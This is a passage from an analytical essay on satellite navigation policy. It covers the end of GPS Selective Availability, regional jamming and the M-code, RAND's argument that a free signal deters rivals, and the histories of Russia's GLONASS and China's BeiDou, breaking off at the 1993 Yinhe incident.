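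Officials publicly denied that rival systems had influenced the decision. When a reporter at the briefing asked whether systems under development elsewhere had prompted it, James Baker, who headed the government's ocean and weather agency, said that other countries' plans were "not really a driver". He may not have known about the memorandum. Berger and Lane also mentioned Galileo only briefly in it, as something that a decision at that moment might influence. Officials seem to have decided to act because of the military assessment, with Europe as an added reason to act soon.

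The order Clinton signed was narrower than the announcement suggested. It required the Pentagon to set Selective Availability to zero on all satellites, keep the military encryption running, and do nothing that would prevent it from reactivating the degradation later. Berger and Lane explained that the feature would be expensive to remove and might be useful against a sudden, unforeseen threat.

The deliberate errors stopped at about 04:05 Universal Time on 2 May. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, a US government page, shows that they vanished within a minute or two at stations as far apart as Kentucky, Antarctica, Siberia and Wuhan in China. At the Kentucky station, 95% of the receiver's calculated positions fell within 45.0 metres of the centre on 1 May, and within 6.3 metres on 3 May.

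The station's accuracy improved about sevenfold from 45 metres, which was already much better than the official 100. Its two-frequency receiver could correct for the ionosphere, which most civilian receivers of the time could not. The government told ordinary users to expect accuracy of 10 to 20 metres or better. They didn't have to replace or adjust anything.

### From a worldwide restriction to a local one

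The Pentagon could not have confined Selective Availability to one region. A GPS satellite is above the horizon for about 38% of the Earth's surface at any moment, and everyone in that area receives the same false clock time. That area also shifts as the satellite moves. An operator who wants to disrupt GPS in Iraq but not in Germany has to interfere with the signal near the ground.

Jamming can deny GPS within a single region. The signal is extremely faint when it reaches a receiver, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown it out. Tests in the 1990s showed that a one-watt jammer could disable a commercial receiver 22 km away, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Congress had told the Pentagon in a 1997 law to develop measures of this sort, and the official *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) described regional denial as a replacement for global degradation.

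Most of the world clearly gained when the United States replaced Selective Availability with jamming in war zones. Pilots, farmers and telephone companies elsewhere no longer had to work with a degraded signal. Inside a war zone, though, jamming leaves an enemy with no position at all, while Selective Availability had left one accurate to 100 metres, which is enough to find a town or follow a coast. A government that thought it might one day fight the United States, or live next door to someone who did, had little reason to feel safer after May 2000. As the open signal improved, that government's armed forces stood to lose more if they relied on it.

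### A military signal that survives the jamming

Jamming civilian GPS in one area is useful only if the army doing it can still navigate. This was difficult in the 1990s because the open C/A code and the encrypted military code shared the main GPS frequency, L1. A jammer strong enough to deny the open signal to an enemy could also disrupt the military code for American troops nearby. Most military receivers also still needed the C/A code to find the military code, so a receiver switched on inside the jammed area might never lock on to it.

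The National Research Council had proposed jamming L1 and letting American forces rely on the military code on a second frequency, L2. That required receivers that could find the encrypted code without help. The council thought the military could learn to operate this way in less than three years.

The Pentagon also wanted a new signal, which became the M-code. It puts most of its power into two bands, one on either side of the central frequency used by the civilian C/A code. Jamming the centre can therefore block the civilian signal while leaving the M-code largely unaffected. This arrangement later caused a dispute with the European Union, which had planned a Galileo signal that overlapped the M-code.

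A 1997 memorandum tied civilian improvements to military ones. The Department of Transportation agreed to pay for a second civilian signal, and the Department of Defense agreed to look into a better military one. Porteous and Kaplan argue that opening GPS gave the Pentagon a politically attractive way to justify a new military programme when defence budgets were shrinking. The memorandum gives their argument at least some support, because it ensured that civilians would not get the C/A code on a second frequency, L2, until a new military capability was in operation.

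### Removing the feature from the satellites

Seven years after Clinton's announcement, the satellites could still degrade the signal, and the Air Force planned to put the same feature, Selective Availability, into the next generation, GPS III. When a new government advisory board discussed in March 2007 whether this made sense, its chairman, former defence secretary James Schlesinger, could not think of any situation in which Selective Availability would be credible, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals*. A NASA official told the board that many countries still distrusted GPS because they believed the feature would let the United States turn the whole system off.

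Selective Availability made positions less accurate but did not switch anything off, so those countries misunderstood how it worked. Their worry was still reasonable, because the organisation that commands the satellites can stop them transmitting with or without a feature for adding errors.

On 18 September 2007 President George W. Bush accepted the Pentagon's recommendation to stop buying satellites with Selective Availability. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) said this would eliminate "a source of uncertainty" that had concerned civilian users worldwide. Civilian accuracy did not change, since the degradation was already at zero. The decision made Clinton's promise harder to reverse, because a later president could not easily add equipment to a satellite in orbit. This protection would arrive slowly, as GPS III satellites replaced older ones. It also placed no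 limit on other methods such as local jamming, which does not depend on Selective Availability.

### The cost of keeping the power to deny

Jamming equipment is cheap compared with the M-code system that lets American forces work around jamming. The M-code needs suitable satellites, new receivers in aircraft, ships and missiles, and ground software to manage it. The Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) was to supply that software and replace the control system that commands the satellites.

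The Space Force accepted OCX from the contractor Raytheon in July 2025, after several years of factory tests. It then tested the system with real satellites, ground equipment and receivers, and found problems in so many areas that switching to it would have put existing military and civilian services at risk. The Pentagon cancelled the programme on 17 April 2026 (U.S. Space Force, *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System*, 2026). By January it had cost about $6.27 billion, more than twelve times Money's figure for running GPS for a year in 2000, without adjusting for inflation.

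The Space Force will keep upgrading the old control system, which it has improved in stages over the past ten years. Inside GNSS's *Space Force Terminates GPS Next Generation Ground Control Program* notes that the old system predates the GPS III satellites, and that the cancellation leaves open how the Space Force will expand the M-code and its resistance to jamming. The United States can still deny the open signal in an area it chooses, but it has not finished ensuring that its own forces can navigate there.

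## The argument that a free signal would keep rivals out

While the Pentagon worked on ways to deny GPS inside a war zone, advisers in Washington argued that a free and dependable signal would discourage other countries from building their own satellites. Economists call this entry deterrence. Berger and Lane hoped for it in 2000, when they told Clinton that ending the degradation of GPS might discourage Galileo.

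The argument dates back to at least 1984, when a Pentagon report to Congress on user charges warned that a fee would encourage people to use GLONASS or Geostar, a private American scheme for finding positions by satellite. Pace and colleagues, who cite that report, set out the argument much more fully in their 1995 RAND study for the White House.

### Why RAND expected no serious competitor

Pace and colleagues thought the no-fee policy had left competitors with little incentive to enter, "since it is difficult to compete against a free service". They considered a full rival to GPS unlikely as long as the United States kept funding replacement satellites steadily, running the system competently and charging nobody for the signal. A fee would encourage rivals, because they could undercut it. They also warned against changing the civilian signal unilaterally, for example by encrypting it.

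In *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*, a short summary of the study, Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) wrote that if America proved unreliable, it would still have GPS for its own forces but could lose the economic and diplomatic benefits of its investment.

GLONASS was nearly complete by then, but proponents of this argument did not change their minds. Russia had paid the whole cost of an independent system and earned almost nothing from selling equipment, because GLONASS receivers were rare outside Russia. The proponents expected some people to use GLONASS to supplement GPS, and thought it would become a true alternative only if American support for GPS faltered.

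The United States also gave up very little by not charging. Pace and colleagues estimated that a $50 tax on each American receiver would raise $75 million in 2000, based on expected sales of about 1.5 million. GPS cost around $400 million a year, and the tax would have made American receivers more expensive than foreign ones. Charging for the open signal itself would have required expensive changes to the system.

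### What a private competitor would have to earn

A second constellation did not look especially expensive. Pace and colleagues quote a 1993 estimate of $770 million to $1.4 billion for a stand-alone civilian system. The higher figure was based on government procurement prices, and the lower one on smaller satellites without military equipment such as sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Putting navigation equipment on communications satellites would have cost $1 billion to $2 billion. The United States had spent more than $10 billion developing and deploying GPS, but a latecomer would not have had to repeat all the research.

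Earning the money back was the hard part. For every $100 million that a private investor put in, Pace and colleagues estimated these annual needs, in millions of dollars:

15 (interest) + 20 (repaying investors) + 30 (return on investment) + 35 (taxes) = 100

To clear $100 million a year, the company would need revenue of $200 million to $250 million. At the same ratio, covering the $770 million for the cheaper constellation would take at least $1.5 billion a year. *Charting the Future*, a joint study by the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council, put the world market for GPS products and services at about $2 billion at the time, and none of that money paid for the open signal.

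The calculation is rough and probably overstates the revenue the company would need, since it seems to count both interest and an investor's return on much the same money. But even a quarter of that revenue would have been hard to collect from people who could already get a good signal for free.

Pace and colleagues found one company that had considered an alternative to GPS. It was planning a mobile satellite network that needed exact time, and had studied the cost of supplying its own. This was feasible but would have lengthened the payback period by about a year. The company chose GPS and kept its own design in reserve in case access changed. The free signal deterred the company from building an alternative only because it trusted American policy.

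### Programmes that do not need customers

Pace and colleagues also described a spectrum of reasons for going into space, an idea they credit to Jeff Kingwell of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. At the commercial end, countries pick the activities that make money soonest, such as GPS applications, interpreting satellite images or selling ground stations. At the other end, they want autonomy, meaning their own satellites and rockets. As countries move toward autonomy, the commercial case weakens, and governments have to justify the spending on grounds of national security, prestige or science.

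This distinction shows a weakness in the forecast. A free signal removes the commercial reason to build a rival, but neither of the two existing global systems was built for commercial reasons. Pace and colleagues themselves say that no commercial case existed for spending $10 billion on GPS, and that the United States built it for military advantage. The Soviet Union also had military reasons for building GLONASS.

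They came close to saying so when they wrote that a competing service would have to differ from GPS, and that the difference could be political, with regional or international ownership for the sake of national pride or uninterrupted service. But they treated this as a feature that an operator might sell by encrypting the signal and charging for it. A government that wants its own system for political reasons doesn't need to charge users, because it can fund the system with taxes.

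They also listed few possible builders, naming only Russia, Europe and Japan as having the necessary range of satellite factories and launchers. They left out China, although elsewhere in the study they described it as a major potential source of military and commercial competition in GPS. They did expect the American lead to be temporary, and warned that foreign capabilities, including the ability to build autonomous systems, would grow.

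### Access and control

The United States was offering other countries access to GPS but keeping control of it, including the power to stop the service.

Private buyers were mostly content with access. Japanese manufacturers told Pace and colleagues that they wanted a stable policy and no fees, and did not seem to care who owned the satellites. Governments were warier, and many European states had laws requiring state control of navigation aids that lives depended on. NATO was slow to abandon older equipment because it feared political dependence. The Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* reported that users from Japan to Europe were increasingly reluctant to adopt GPS as their standard. That blurs the difference between private buyers and governments, since foreign customers were buying receivers in large numbers while their governments hesitated.

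Pace and colleagues wanted to reassure those governments through formal agreements, but advised against taking their money. They argued that direct payments would create a contractual relationship and give foreigners an unnecessary degree of influence over GPS. Countries that used GPS for free had none of the claim on the supplier that a paying customer usually has.

The two academies were more worried about rivals. In *Charting the Future*, their chairmen wrote that Selective Availability "sustains foreign doubts about the U.S. commitment" to GPS as a lasting global utility. They thought some governments were understandably reluctant to rely fully on the system while the Pentagon reserved the right to vary its accuracy. Selective Availability was also encouraging speculation about alternative systems.

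The panel from the National Academy of Public Administration went further, warning that concerns about control and national sovereignty could lead to a competing system even though the civilian signal was free. It saw unease about relying on the American military as an incentive to build a system under multilateral control. The panel therefore wanted the United States to consult other countries more seriously and perhaps accept contributions from them.

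Even so, the panel wanted the United States to keep owning the system, and the chairmen thought it was too early to commit to joint international governance. Foreign governments that were consulted would have had more influence than before, but they still could not have kept the satellites broadcasting if the United States wanted to stop.

The studies also disagreed about whether GPS was a natural monopoly, a service that one supplier can provide more cheaply than several. The academies' panel thought it was, because the initial investment is large and the average cost keeps falling as more people use the system. Pace and colleagues rejected the label, arguing that a second system that seemed superfluous to one country might not seem so to another.

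A second free signal adds fairly little for a motorist who already has a good one, so building it looks wasteful if the aim is to serve the world at the lowest cost. But a defence ministry may want a second system because another country controls the first.

### A government's calculation

Neither study wrote the logic down as a formula, but it fits in one line. A government builds its own system if

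S + p × L + G > C

S is the value of the service that the country cannot get from GPS, p is the chance that it loses GPS during the life of its own system, and L is the damage if that happens. G is the gain to industry and national prestige, and C is the cost of building and running the system. Only losses that a national system would prevent belong in p × L. For example, owning some of the satellites does not help much if an enemy jams every satellite signal around an airport.

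Here is an example with invented numbers, in billions of dollars over twenty years. A country that is not an American ally can build a system for 10 and expects industrial and prestige gains of 2. If GPS did not exist, satellite navigation would be worth 12 to it, and it would have no foreign service to lose:

12 + 0 + 2 = 14

That is more than 10, so it builds. Now suppose that the United States offers GPS free. The service that the country still lacks, mainly a restricted signal for its own armed forces, is worth only 2. Few people use GPS yet, so losing it would cost 20, and the government puts the chance of that at 5%:

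2 + 0.05 × 20 + 2 = 5

The country relies on GPS, just as Pace and colleagues would expect. Fifteen years later its airports, telephone networks and power grid all use the free signal, and losing it would cost 150:

2 + 0.05 × 150 + 2 = 11.5

Now it builds, although the American offer is no worse. The free signal cut S from 12 to 2, but it left p unchanged and raised L by attracting users. If the United States then improves the open signal, S might fall from 2 to 1, which still leaves a total of 10.5. A better signal may also attract more users and raise L again.

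A close ally might put the chance of losing GPS at 1% instead of 5%. With everything else the same, its total is 2 + 1.5 + 2 = 5.5, so it keeps relying on GPS. The break-even point at this level of dependence is a 4% chance of loss over twenty years, or roughly one in 500 each year. Washington would have to convince a foreign government that the risk was smaller than that, and a letter or policy statement can hardly do so when the government is thinking about a war that neither side has planned.

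A country that grows more dependent on GPS doesn't have to build its own constellation, because there are cheaper ways to reduce L. Pace and colleagues suggested keeping local or regional navigation aids, such as the Loran-C radio beacons that the US Coast Guard was handing over to the countries where they stood. If such a backup halved the loss in the example to 75, the total would drop to 7.75 and the country would not build its own system. But a free satellite signal makes beacons look like a waste of money, which had been part of Busey's case for GPS in 1991.

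The expected loss, p times L, probably also understates how much governments value having their own system. The United States is most likely to deny GPS during a military crisis, when losing it would do the most damage, so L should be the loss in a crisis, not on an average day. Governments may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of defeat.

A private company, by contrast, builds a rival system only if customers will pay enough to cover its costs and give investors a return. The loss L would fall on airlines, telephone companies and armies, so the company can include it in its calculation only if those users pay in advance for protection. Few will do so while GPS is free and working, which helps to explain why the later attempt to finance Galileo privately failed. A government is responsible for all of those users and can tax them. A free signal therefore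 strongly deters companies but deters states much less.

### What the rival programmes can test

The RAND forecast and the academies' warning lead to different expectations about what other countries would do after 1995. The first column below shows what to expect if a free, reliable service removes most of the reason to build a rival, and the second shows what to expect if governments want control.

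| | If a free service is enough | If governments want control |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds | Almost nobody, while GPS stays free and reliable | Large states that can imagine a serious dispute with Washington |
| When they commit money | After an American lapse, such as a funding gap or a new fee | After a political shock, or as they come to depend on GPS |
| What they build | Supplements that make GPS more accurate | Complete systems with their own control stations and restricted signals |
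| What happens after the degradation ends in 2000 | Interest in rival systems fades | Plans continue |
| What they charge | A fee for something better than GPS | Nothing for the open signal |

Private investors would probably stay away under either view, so their absence doesn't favour one over the other. Even a trusted ally could build its own system to support its industry or gain prestige, which complicates the comparison further. If these were the main motives, one would expect governments to fight over contracts for their own companies and push domestic manufacturers to use the new signal. A programme can have several motives, and officials may prefer to talk about the most respectable one.

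Russia had begun GLONASS long before 1995, so a free GPS signal could not have deterred it from starting. The test for Russia is instead whether the government let the system decay once its citizens could use GPS for free, and whether it then paid to restore it.

The RAND forecast also depended on American policy, so a rival that appeared after Washington imposed a fee or let the constellation run down would not have disproved it. But the United States has charged no fee for the open signal since 1995 and has kept GPS running, so complete new systems do count against the forecast. One could still defend it by treating every foreign worry about American intentions as the "policy instability" that Pace and colleagues warned of, but then no rival could have disproved it.

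## Russia: a military programme older than the American offer

The Soviet Union decided to build GLONASS more than four years before the United States publicly offered GPS to civilians abroad. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers authorised the system in December 1976, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica, and the first satellite was launched on 12 October 1982. The Pentagon published a notice offering GPS to civilians worldwide in April 1981, and Reagan offered it to airliners in September 1983.

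The satellites' manufacturer cited a different order, dated 29 August 1979, in slides for a 2015 workshop run by UNOOSA, the United Nations space office. That order may have been a later approval of the same project, but it still predates the Pentagon's notice by 19 months.

The launch table in Johnson's *GLONASS Spacecraft* (1994) lists two more navigation satellites launched on 10 August 1983, three weeks before the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007. New satellites could take up to 25 days to reach their positions and finish their checks, so the pair may not have been in service that night.

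### What the Soviet armed forces wanted

Johnson, an American specialist in Soviet space programmes, traces GLONASS to the Ministry of Defence in the early 1970s, and above all to the navy. The navy already had navigation satellites that followed the American Transit system and relied on the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency as a satellite passes. A single pass gave latitude and longitude to within about 500 metres, but no altitude or speed. Users of the four-satellite Tsikada system had to wait up to two hours for a satellite and then spend five or six minutes on the fix, according to *About GLONASS*, a history from GLONASS IAC, Russia's official information centre for the system. This was workable for ships but not for fast aircraft or missiles.

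The ministry wanted one system for its land, sea, air and space forces, and it could see from GPS how to build one. By September 1984 the Soviet test satellites were in the same arrangement as the GPS test satellites had been in August 1980. GPS therefore influenced the Soviet programme as a military capability to match.

According to Encyclopedia Astronautica, Moscow publicly described the 1982 launch as part of a system for civil aircraft and for merchant and fishing ships. Russian accounts no longer make this claim. Interfax's *Roscosmos CEO* (2026) says that the designers of GLONASS intended it for military use.

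### Russia's own free signal

The Soviet Union also offered its signal to foreigners. In May 1988 it gave ICAO the technical details of GLONASS for use by civil aircraft, three years before Busey presented the American offer in Montreal. In those documents it promised 10 to 12 working satellites by 1990 and 21 by 1995.

Russia kept the offer open after the Soviet Union broke up. A decree of 7 March 1995 opened GLONASS to civilians free of charge, according to GIM International's *Glonass: Dawn, Decline and Revival*. In a 2007 paper for ICAO, *Status of the GLONASS System and Its Use Within GNSS*, the Russian government says it extended free use to international civil aviation under an agreement of 26 June 1996.

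GLONASS had no equivalent of Selective Availability, which made it attractive while the United States was still degrading GPS. 3S Navigation, a Californian company, listed this among the advantages of its combined GPS and GLONASS receivers in an advertisement beside Johnson's article. But GLONASS had only 10 to 12 satellites, so its coverage was incomplete. Users could count on two-dimensional positions for at least 15 hours a day, and south of 50 degrees latitude three-dimensional service could disappear for up to eight hours.

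### From 24 satellites to six

Russia finished its constellation even though GPS was already free and working. In mid-1994, half a year after the Pentagon declared the open GPS service ready, Russia had about 12 GLONASS satellites in operation. That August it began filling the third and last of its orbital planes. It reached 24 satellites in December 1995 and declared the full system operational on 18 January 1996, according to Zak's *Deployment of the GLONASS constellation*.

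The decline began almost immediately. The number of working satellites had fallen to seven by 2001 and to six near the end of that year.

The satellites' short lives made GLONASS expensive to keep up. The first generation had a design life of about three and a half years, so a full constellation needed

24 satellites ÷ 3.5 years ≈ 7 new satellites a year

A Proton rocket carried three satellites at a time, so keeping the system running required two or three launches a year. Earlier models had shorter service lives, and the first ten satellites averaged 14 months. By the summer of 1994 the programme had put 53 satellites into orbit, of which about a dozen were working. After December 1995 Russia launched no replacements for at least three years.

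Russia's official history cites cuts in space funding, which fell by about 80% between 1989 and 1999, as the cause. Teaching material from Penn State also cites trouble over the Baikonur launch site, which was by then in independent Kazakhstan. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin authorised Proton launch pads at Plesetsk, in Russia, but two years later the government still had not released the money, so the shortage was visible before the constellation was complete.

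The other explanation, that free GPS made GLONASS seem unnecessary, has some merit. GLONASS IAC calls the lack of civilian equipment and users "a great drawback" of the system in 1995. A Russian shipowner or surveyor could buy a GPS receiver and pay nothing for the signal, so few civilians had reason to complain as the Russian satellites failed. This probably made it easier for the government to neglect the system. The Russian paper for ICAO attributes the decline to "economical and political reasons" without specifying the political ones, but a government would be unlikely to admit that it had been tempted to rely on the Americans.

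But Moscow did not act as if it had settled for GPS. In October 1998 it was offering Europe a share in developing a joint system, and the European transport commissioner, Neil Kinnock, welcomed the offer but warned about Russia's economic and political situation, as Moxon reported for Flightglobal. In February 1999 a presidential decree ordered the government to sustain and develop GLONASS and made the civilian space agency its second customer, alongside the Ministry of Defence. The agency then had trouble getting its share of the money, according to Inside GNSS's *GLONASS: The Once and Future GNSS*. The shortfall seems to reflect a lack of money more than a decision to give up on GLONASS.

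### Recovery with oil money

The 1990s alone cannot separate the two explanations, because Russia was poor and GPS was free at the same time. The next decade is more useful because Russia became richer while GPS stayed free and got much better.

In August 2001, fifteen months after Clinton ended the degradation of GPS, the Russian government adopted a programme to restore GLONASS between 2002 and 2011. This timing suggests that the free American signal was not the main cause of GLONASS's decline, since making that signal several times more accurate should have made the decline worse. According to the ICAO paper, the programme was meant to serve Russia's economy and security, maintain its navigation technology, and guarantee a free signal to users worldwide.

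Spending on GLONASS grew with Russia's economy. Zak reports 600 million roubles in 2001 for developing a new satellite, GLONASS-M, and 11.8 billion roubles for the whole system in the 2007 budget, twice the previous year's amount. Total spending from 2001 to 2011 was about 140 billion roubles, or $4.7 billion. Inside GNSS attributes much of the improvement in Russia's finances to rising oil prices.

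Longer-lasting satellites also helped. GLONASS-M satellites are designed to last seven years, which cuts replacements to three or four a year. Their successor, GLONASS-K, should last ten years, needing only two or three replacements a year.

In December 2001 the head of the space agency, Yuri Koptev, promised to restore the system within three years, but at the end of 2007 only 13 satellites were working. A launch failure in December 2010 destroyed three more satellites. The constellation returned to 24 satellites in the autumn of 2011, about seven years after Koptev's target.

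Russia used compulsion as well as money to get people to use GLONASS. In May 2007 the president decreed that everyone in the world would have free and unlimited access to its civilian signals. The government also promoted a requirement that official users carry combined GLONASS and GPS receivers, and in 2010 a deputy prime minister proposed a 25% import duty on GPS devices that could not use GLONASS.

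Russia told ICAO in 2007 that its authorities were "not in a position to restrict or discriminate" between satellite systems. A little over five years later, AIN's *Russian Mandate Raises Concerns about GNSS Charges* (2013) reported that Russia would require GLONASS receivers in every aircraft on its civil register. Airlines could still use GPS, but only alongside GLONASS.

A government has little need for such rules if people already want the product. Free GPS seems to have affected Russian receiver sales roughly as Pace and colleagues expected, and for a while Russia had a navigation system with hardly any civilian users. The state kept funding the system anyway and used the rules to build a market. By 2023, annual shipments of GLONASS-capable receivers exceeded 25 million in Russia alone, according to *GLONASS the decade of transition to CDMA signals* (2023).

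### Old satellites, sanctions and war

Many working GLONASS satellites are well past their design lives. In October 2025, a new satellite replaced one launched in 2007 (Steigenberger, 2025, *Start of GLONASS R808/R20 signal transmisssion*). Two years earlier, 14 of the 21 GLONASS-M satellites were already past their guarantee periods.

Western sanctions have made GLONASS satellites harder to replace. Foreign electronics once made up as much as 70% of the equipment on each satellite, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Multiple Challenges Hinder Russian Efforts to Modernize Its Satellite Navigation System*, and Russia began losing access to them in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. A study by IDA, an American defence research institute, found that the much broader sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine forced Roscosmos to make most spacecraft components at home. Owning the satellites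 gave Russia control of the signal but did not protect it from losing its foreign suppliers.

From 2013 Russia launched only about two GLONASS satellites a year, compared with three to six before. Part of the drop was deliberate, since Russia expected newer models to last longer. But at two a year,

24 satellites ÷ 2 a year = 12 years

so each satellite has to work for 12 years on average to keep the constellation full. That is five years more than the design life of a GLONASS-M and two more than that of a GLONASS-K.

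So far, enough of the old satellites have lasted. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Satellite Constellation Deteriorates, Increasing Dependency on China* warned in 2024 that Russia had no spares in orbit, yet in early 2026 the constellation was full and had the four spares that Military Periscope lists. These counts don't show how close the old satellites are to failing. Aviation Week (2025) considered it uncertain whether Russia could keep renewing the system without foreign components.

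Launches picked up in the second half of 2026. Podvig (2026), in *Launch of a Glonass-K navigation satellite from Plesetsk*, reported one on 24 August, the first in almost a year. His later posts, *Launch of a Glonass satellite* and *Glonass satellite in orbit*, describe probable GLONASS launches in mid-September and on 7 November. Three launches in under eleven weeks is fast for this programme, though they may only make up for the earlier gap. Roscosmos's head, Dmitry Bakanov, expects accuracy to improve from 8 metres to 2.8 metres in 2027, according to Lenta.ru's *Баканов указал на повышение точности ГЛОНАСС* (2026). That date deserves some scepticism because earlier GLONASS targets slipped.

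The war has made the programme more secretive. In about 2025, Russia stopped naming its military satellites at launch. For the September launch, the authorities warned aircraft and ships only 24 hours before the launch window opened. Zak (2026), in *Soyuz launches milsat from Plesetsk*, suggests they may have wanted to give Ukraine less time to strike the spaceport.

The war also gives Russia a strong reason to want its own signal, because the United States controls GPS and has armed Ukraine. But Russian military users have long carried receivers that use both GPS and GLONASS, according to StrategyPage's *Space*, an April 2026 commentary. The commentary argues that this has lowered the priority of maintaining GLONASS. That argument is a weaker form of the entry-deterrence argument, in which free GPS slowly erodes an existing rival. However, the commentary gives little evidence for it, and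 the launches since August suggest otherwise.

Owning a constellation does not guarantee that Russia can receive its signals at home. In November 2026 the government of the Kaluga region, south-west of Moscow, and the state company that runs Russia's GLONASS emergency-call service expanded a trial that tracks medical vehicles and buses without satellites, according to CNews' *«ЭРА-ГЛОНАСС» обеспечила бесспутниковый мониторинг машин фельдшерской службы и межмуниципальных автобусов* (2026). The most likely reason is the jamming of satellite signals to protect against Ukrainian drones.

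### Whether free access could end an existing programme

Bakanov said in June 2026 that GLONASS gives Russia "absolute sovereignty" in navigation. Officials have an interest in describing an expensive programme this way, but the spending since 2001 supports at least the weaker claim that Moscow would not settle for access to GPS. The free GPS signal drew civilian users away from GLONASS and probably made the government more willing to let satellites fail when it was poor, but the government rebuilt the system once it had money again.

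In 2001, however, Russia still had control stations, a satellite factory, rights to the radio frequencies and engineers who had built the system once before. In the earlier calculation of whether a government builds, C was therefore only the cost of repairing and running GLONASS, and Russia could restore a complete military system for much less than it had cost to create. A government with none of these would have to pay for them all, and a free signal might still deter it from building.

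## China: the fear of being cut off

China had no navigation satellites when the United States began offering GPS, so it is a better test than Russia of whether a free signal can deter a newcomer from building its own system. The signal does seem to have delayed China. Chen Fangyun, a prominent Chinese scientist, proposed a small regional system in 1983, but China took another twenty years to put one into operation. *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) attributes part of the delay to leaders who saw no need to replace a service China already got for free.

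But they consider a shortage of money the most important early obstacle, because the economy was weak and the human spaceflight programme had priority for funding. Chen had to lobby for years, along with allies who included Qian Xuesen, one of China's most influential scientists, and Bu Qingjun, an officer in the army's mapping and navigation bureau. Even then, the project reached the prototype stage only after officials diverted money from other programmes.

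Still, the leaders' reluctance is the best evidence so far for the RAND forecast, since free GPS gave sceptics in Beijing a good argument against building a rival. That argument stopped persuading the leaders in the 2000s, when China had more money and they had come to see relying on GPS as a mistake.

### From two satellites to a global system

Chen's design suited a poor country because it needed only two satellites, both in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. eoPortal's *CNSS (Compass/BeiDou Navigation Satellite System)* explains how it worked. A control station sent a signal to the user's terminal through the satellites, and the terminal replied through both. The station timed the replies to find the user's distance from each satellite. Two distances narrow the position to a circle, and the station used a digital terrain map to find where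 the circle met the ground. It then sent the user the encrypted position.

In 1989 Chinese engineers tested the idea with two communications satellites already in orbit. The finished system, BeiDou-1, was accurate to about 100 metres unaided, which was no better than the deliberately degraded civilian GPS signal. With corrections, it was accurate to better than 20 metres.

The design had other drawbacks for an army. A soldier had to transmit to get a position, which could give the soldier away. The station could handle 540,000 requests an hour, or 150 a second, while any number of people can use GPS at once. The answer also came late. The terminal's reply went up to a satellite and down to the station, and the result made the same trip in reverse, so the signal covered the distance to geostationary orbit four times:

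4 × 36,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 0.48 s

An airliner flying at 250 metres a second travels 120 metres in that time, and a ballistic missile can travel most of a kilometre. But unlike the operator of an open GPS signal, BeiDou-1's operator knew who was using the system and could refuse to answer them.

eoPortal gives 1993 as the year the programme formally began, while *China’s Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson, 2017), a staff report for a US congressional commission, gives 1994. The later generations dropped the two-way method for ordinary positioning and worked like GPS, though China kept a two-way service for short messages.

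| | BeiDou-1 | BeiDou-2 | BeiDou-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launch | October 2000 | April 2007 | November 2017, after test satellites in 2015 and 2016 |
| Service | Operational in May 2003, open to civilians in April 2004 | Regional service in 2012 | Complete in June 2020 |
| Coverage | China and its neighbours | Asia-Pacific | Worldwide |
| Who calculates the position | The control station | The user's receiver | The user's receiver |
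| Accuracy | 100 m, or under 20 m with corrections | 10 m | 10 m, or 5 m in the Asia-Pacific |

BeiDou-2 had technical trouble at first. Its first satellite reportedly carried only Chinese atomic clocks, which had problems, so later satellites also carried Swiss clocks as backups. In 2007, electromagnetic interference degraded the signals badly enough to threaten the programme, but a team of student engineers from a defence university solved the problem.

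The spending shows how much a lack of money had been holding China back. Wilson reports that China spent $2.57 billion from 1994 to 2012, or about $135 million a year. It planned to spend another $6.41 billion to $8.02 billion from 2013 to 2020, or $800 million to $1 billion a year. The total of $9 billion to $10.6 billion is close to the $10 billion the United States had spent on developing and deploying GPS by the mid-1990s, though inflation makes the comparison rough.

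The timing also counts against the idea that a better free signal would deter rivals. China officially started BeiDou-2 in 2005, five years after Clinton ended the degradation of GPS. According to Wilson, China began its big effort to build a navigation industry only after Clinton's decision, because the improved signal had made the commercial potential obvious. In the earlier calculation, the better signal lowered S, the value of what GPS did not provide, but raised G, the industrial gain.

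Even so, the commercial case for building BeiDou was weak. Chinese companies could make GPS receivers, and most did. By one estimate that Pollpeter and colleagues report, BeiDou receivers would need 70% of the Chinese market to offset the system's cost of 60 billion yuan. Even at the best Chinese price, a basic BeiDou receiver then cost several times as much as a comparable GPS unit.

### The lesson of the Gulf War

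The military case was much stronger. Wilson writes that strategists drew a lesson from American forces' use of GPS in the Gulf War in the early 1990s: satellite navigation becomes part of the weapon when an army can use the same coordinates to find a target, pass on its position and guide a weapon to it. For China this meant large numbers of precision-guided missiles, mainly so that the United States would risk heavy losses if it intervened in a war in the western Pacific, and China could hardly rely on an American signal to aim them.

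Chinese military researchers also saw the war as the start of a long contest over navigation signals. According to *国外天基导航干扰监测发展现状研究* (National Key Laboratory of Navigation and Space-Time Technology, 2026), nearly every local conflict since then has involved repeated attempts to jam, fake or strengthen GPS signals.

Yet the Gulf War was a poor example of the United States cutting anyone off from GPS. Washington made the open signal more accurate during the war. Russo (2010), the head of the US government's GPS coordination office, wrote in a letter titled *Iraq, Not U.S., Halted GPS Signals* that Iraq had jammed GPS. The Chinese armed forces could see from the war that the United States might cut them off, but the usual proof comes from two later incidents.

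### The freighter Yinhe

In the summer of 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Under American pressure, ports in the region refused to let it dock, and it spent 24 days in international waters in the Indian Ocean. A joint Saudi and American team then inspected the cargo and found no such chemicals.

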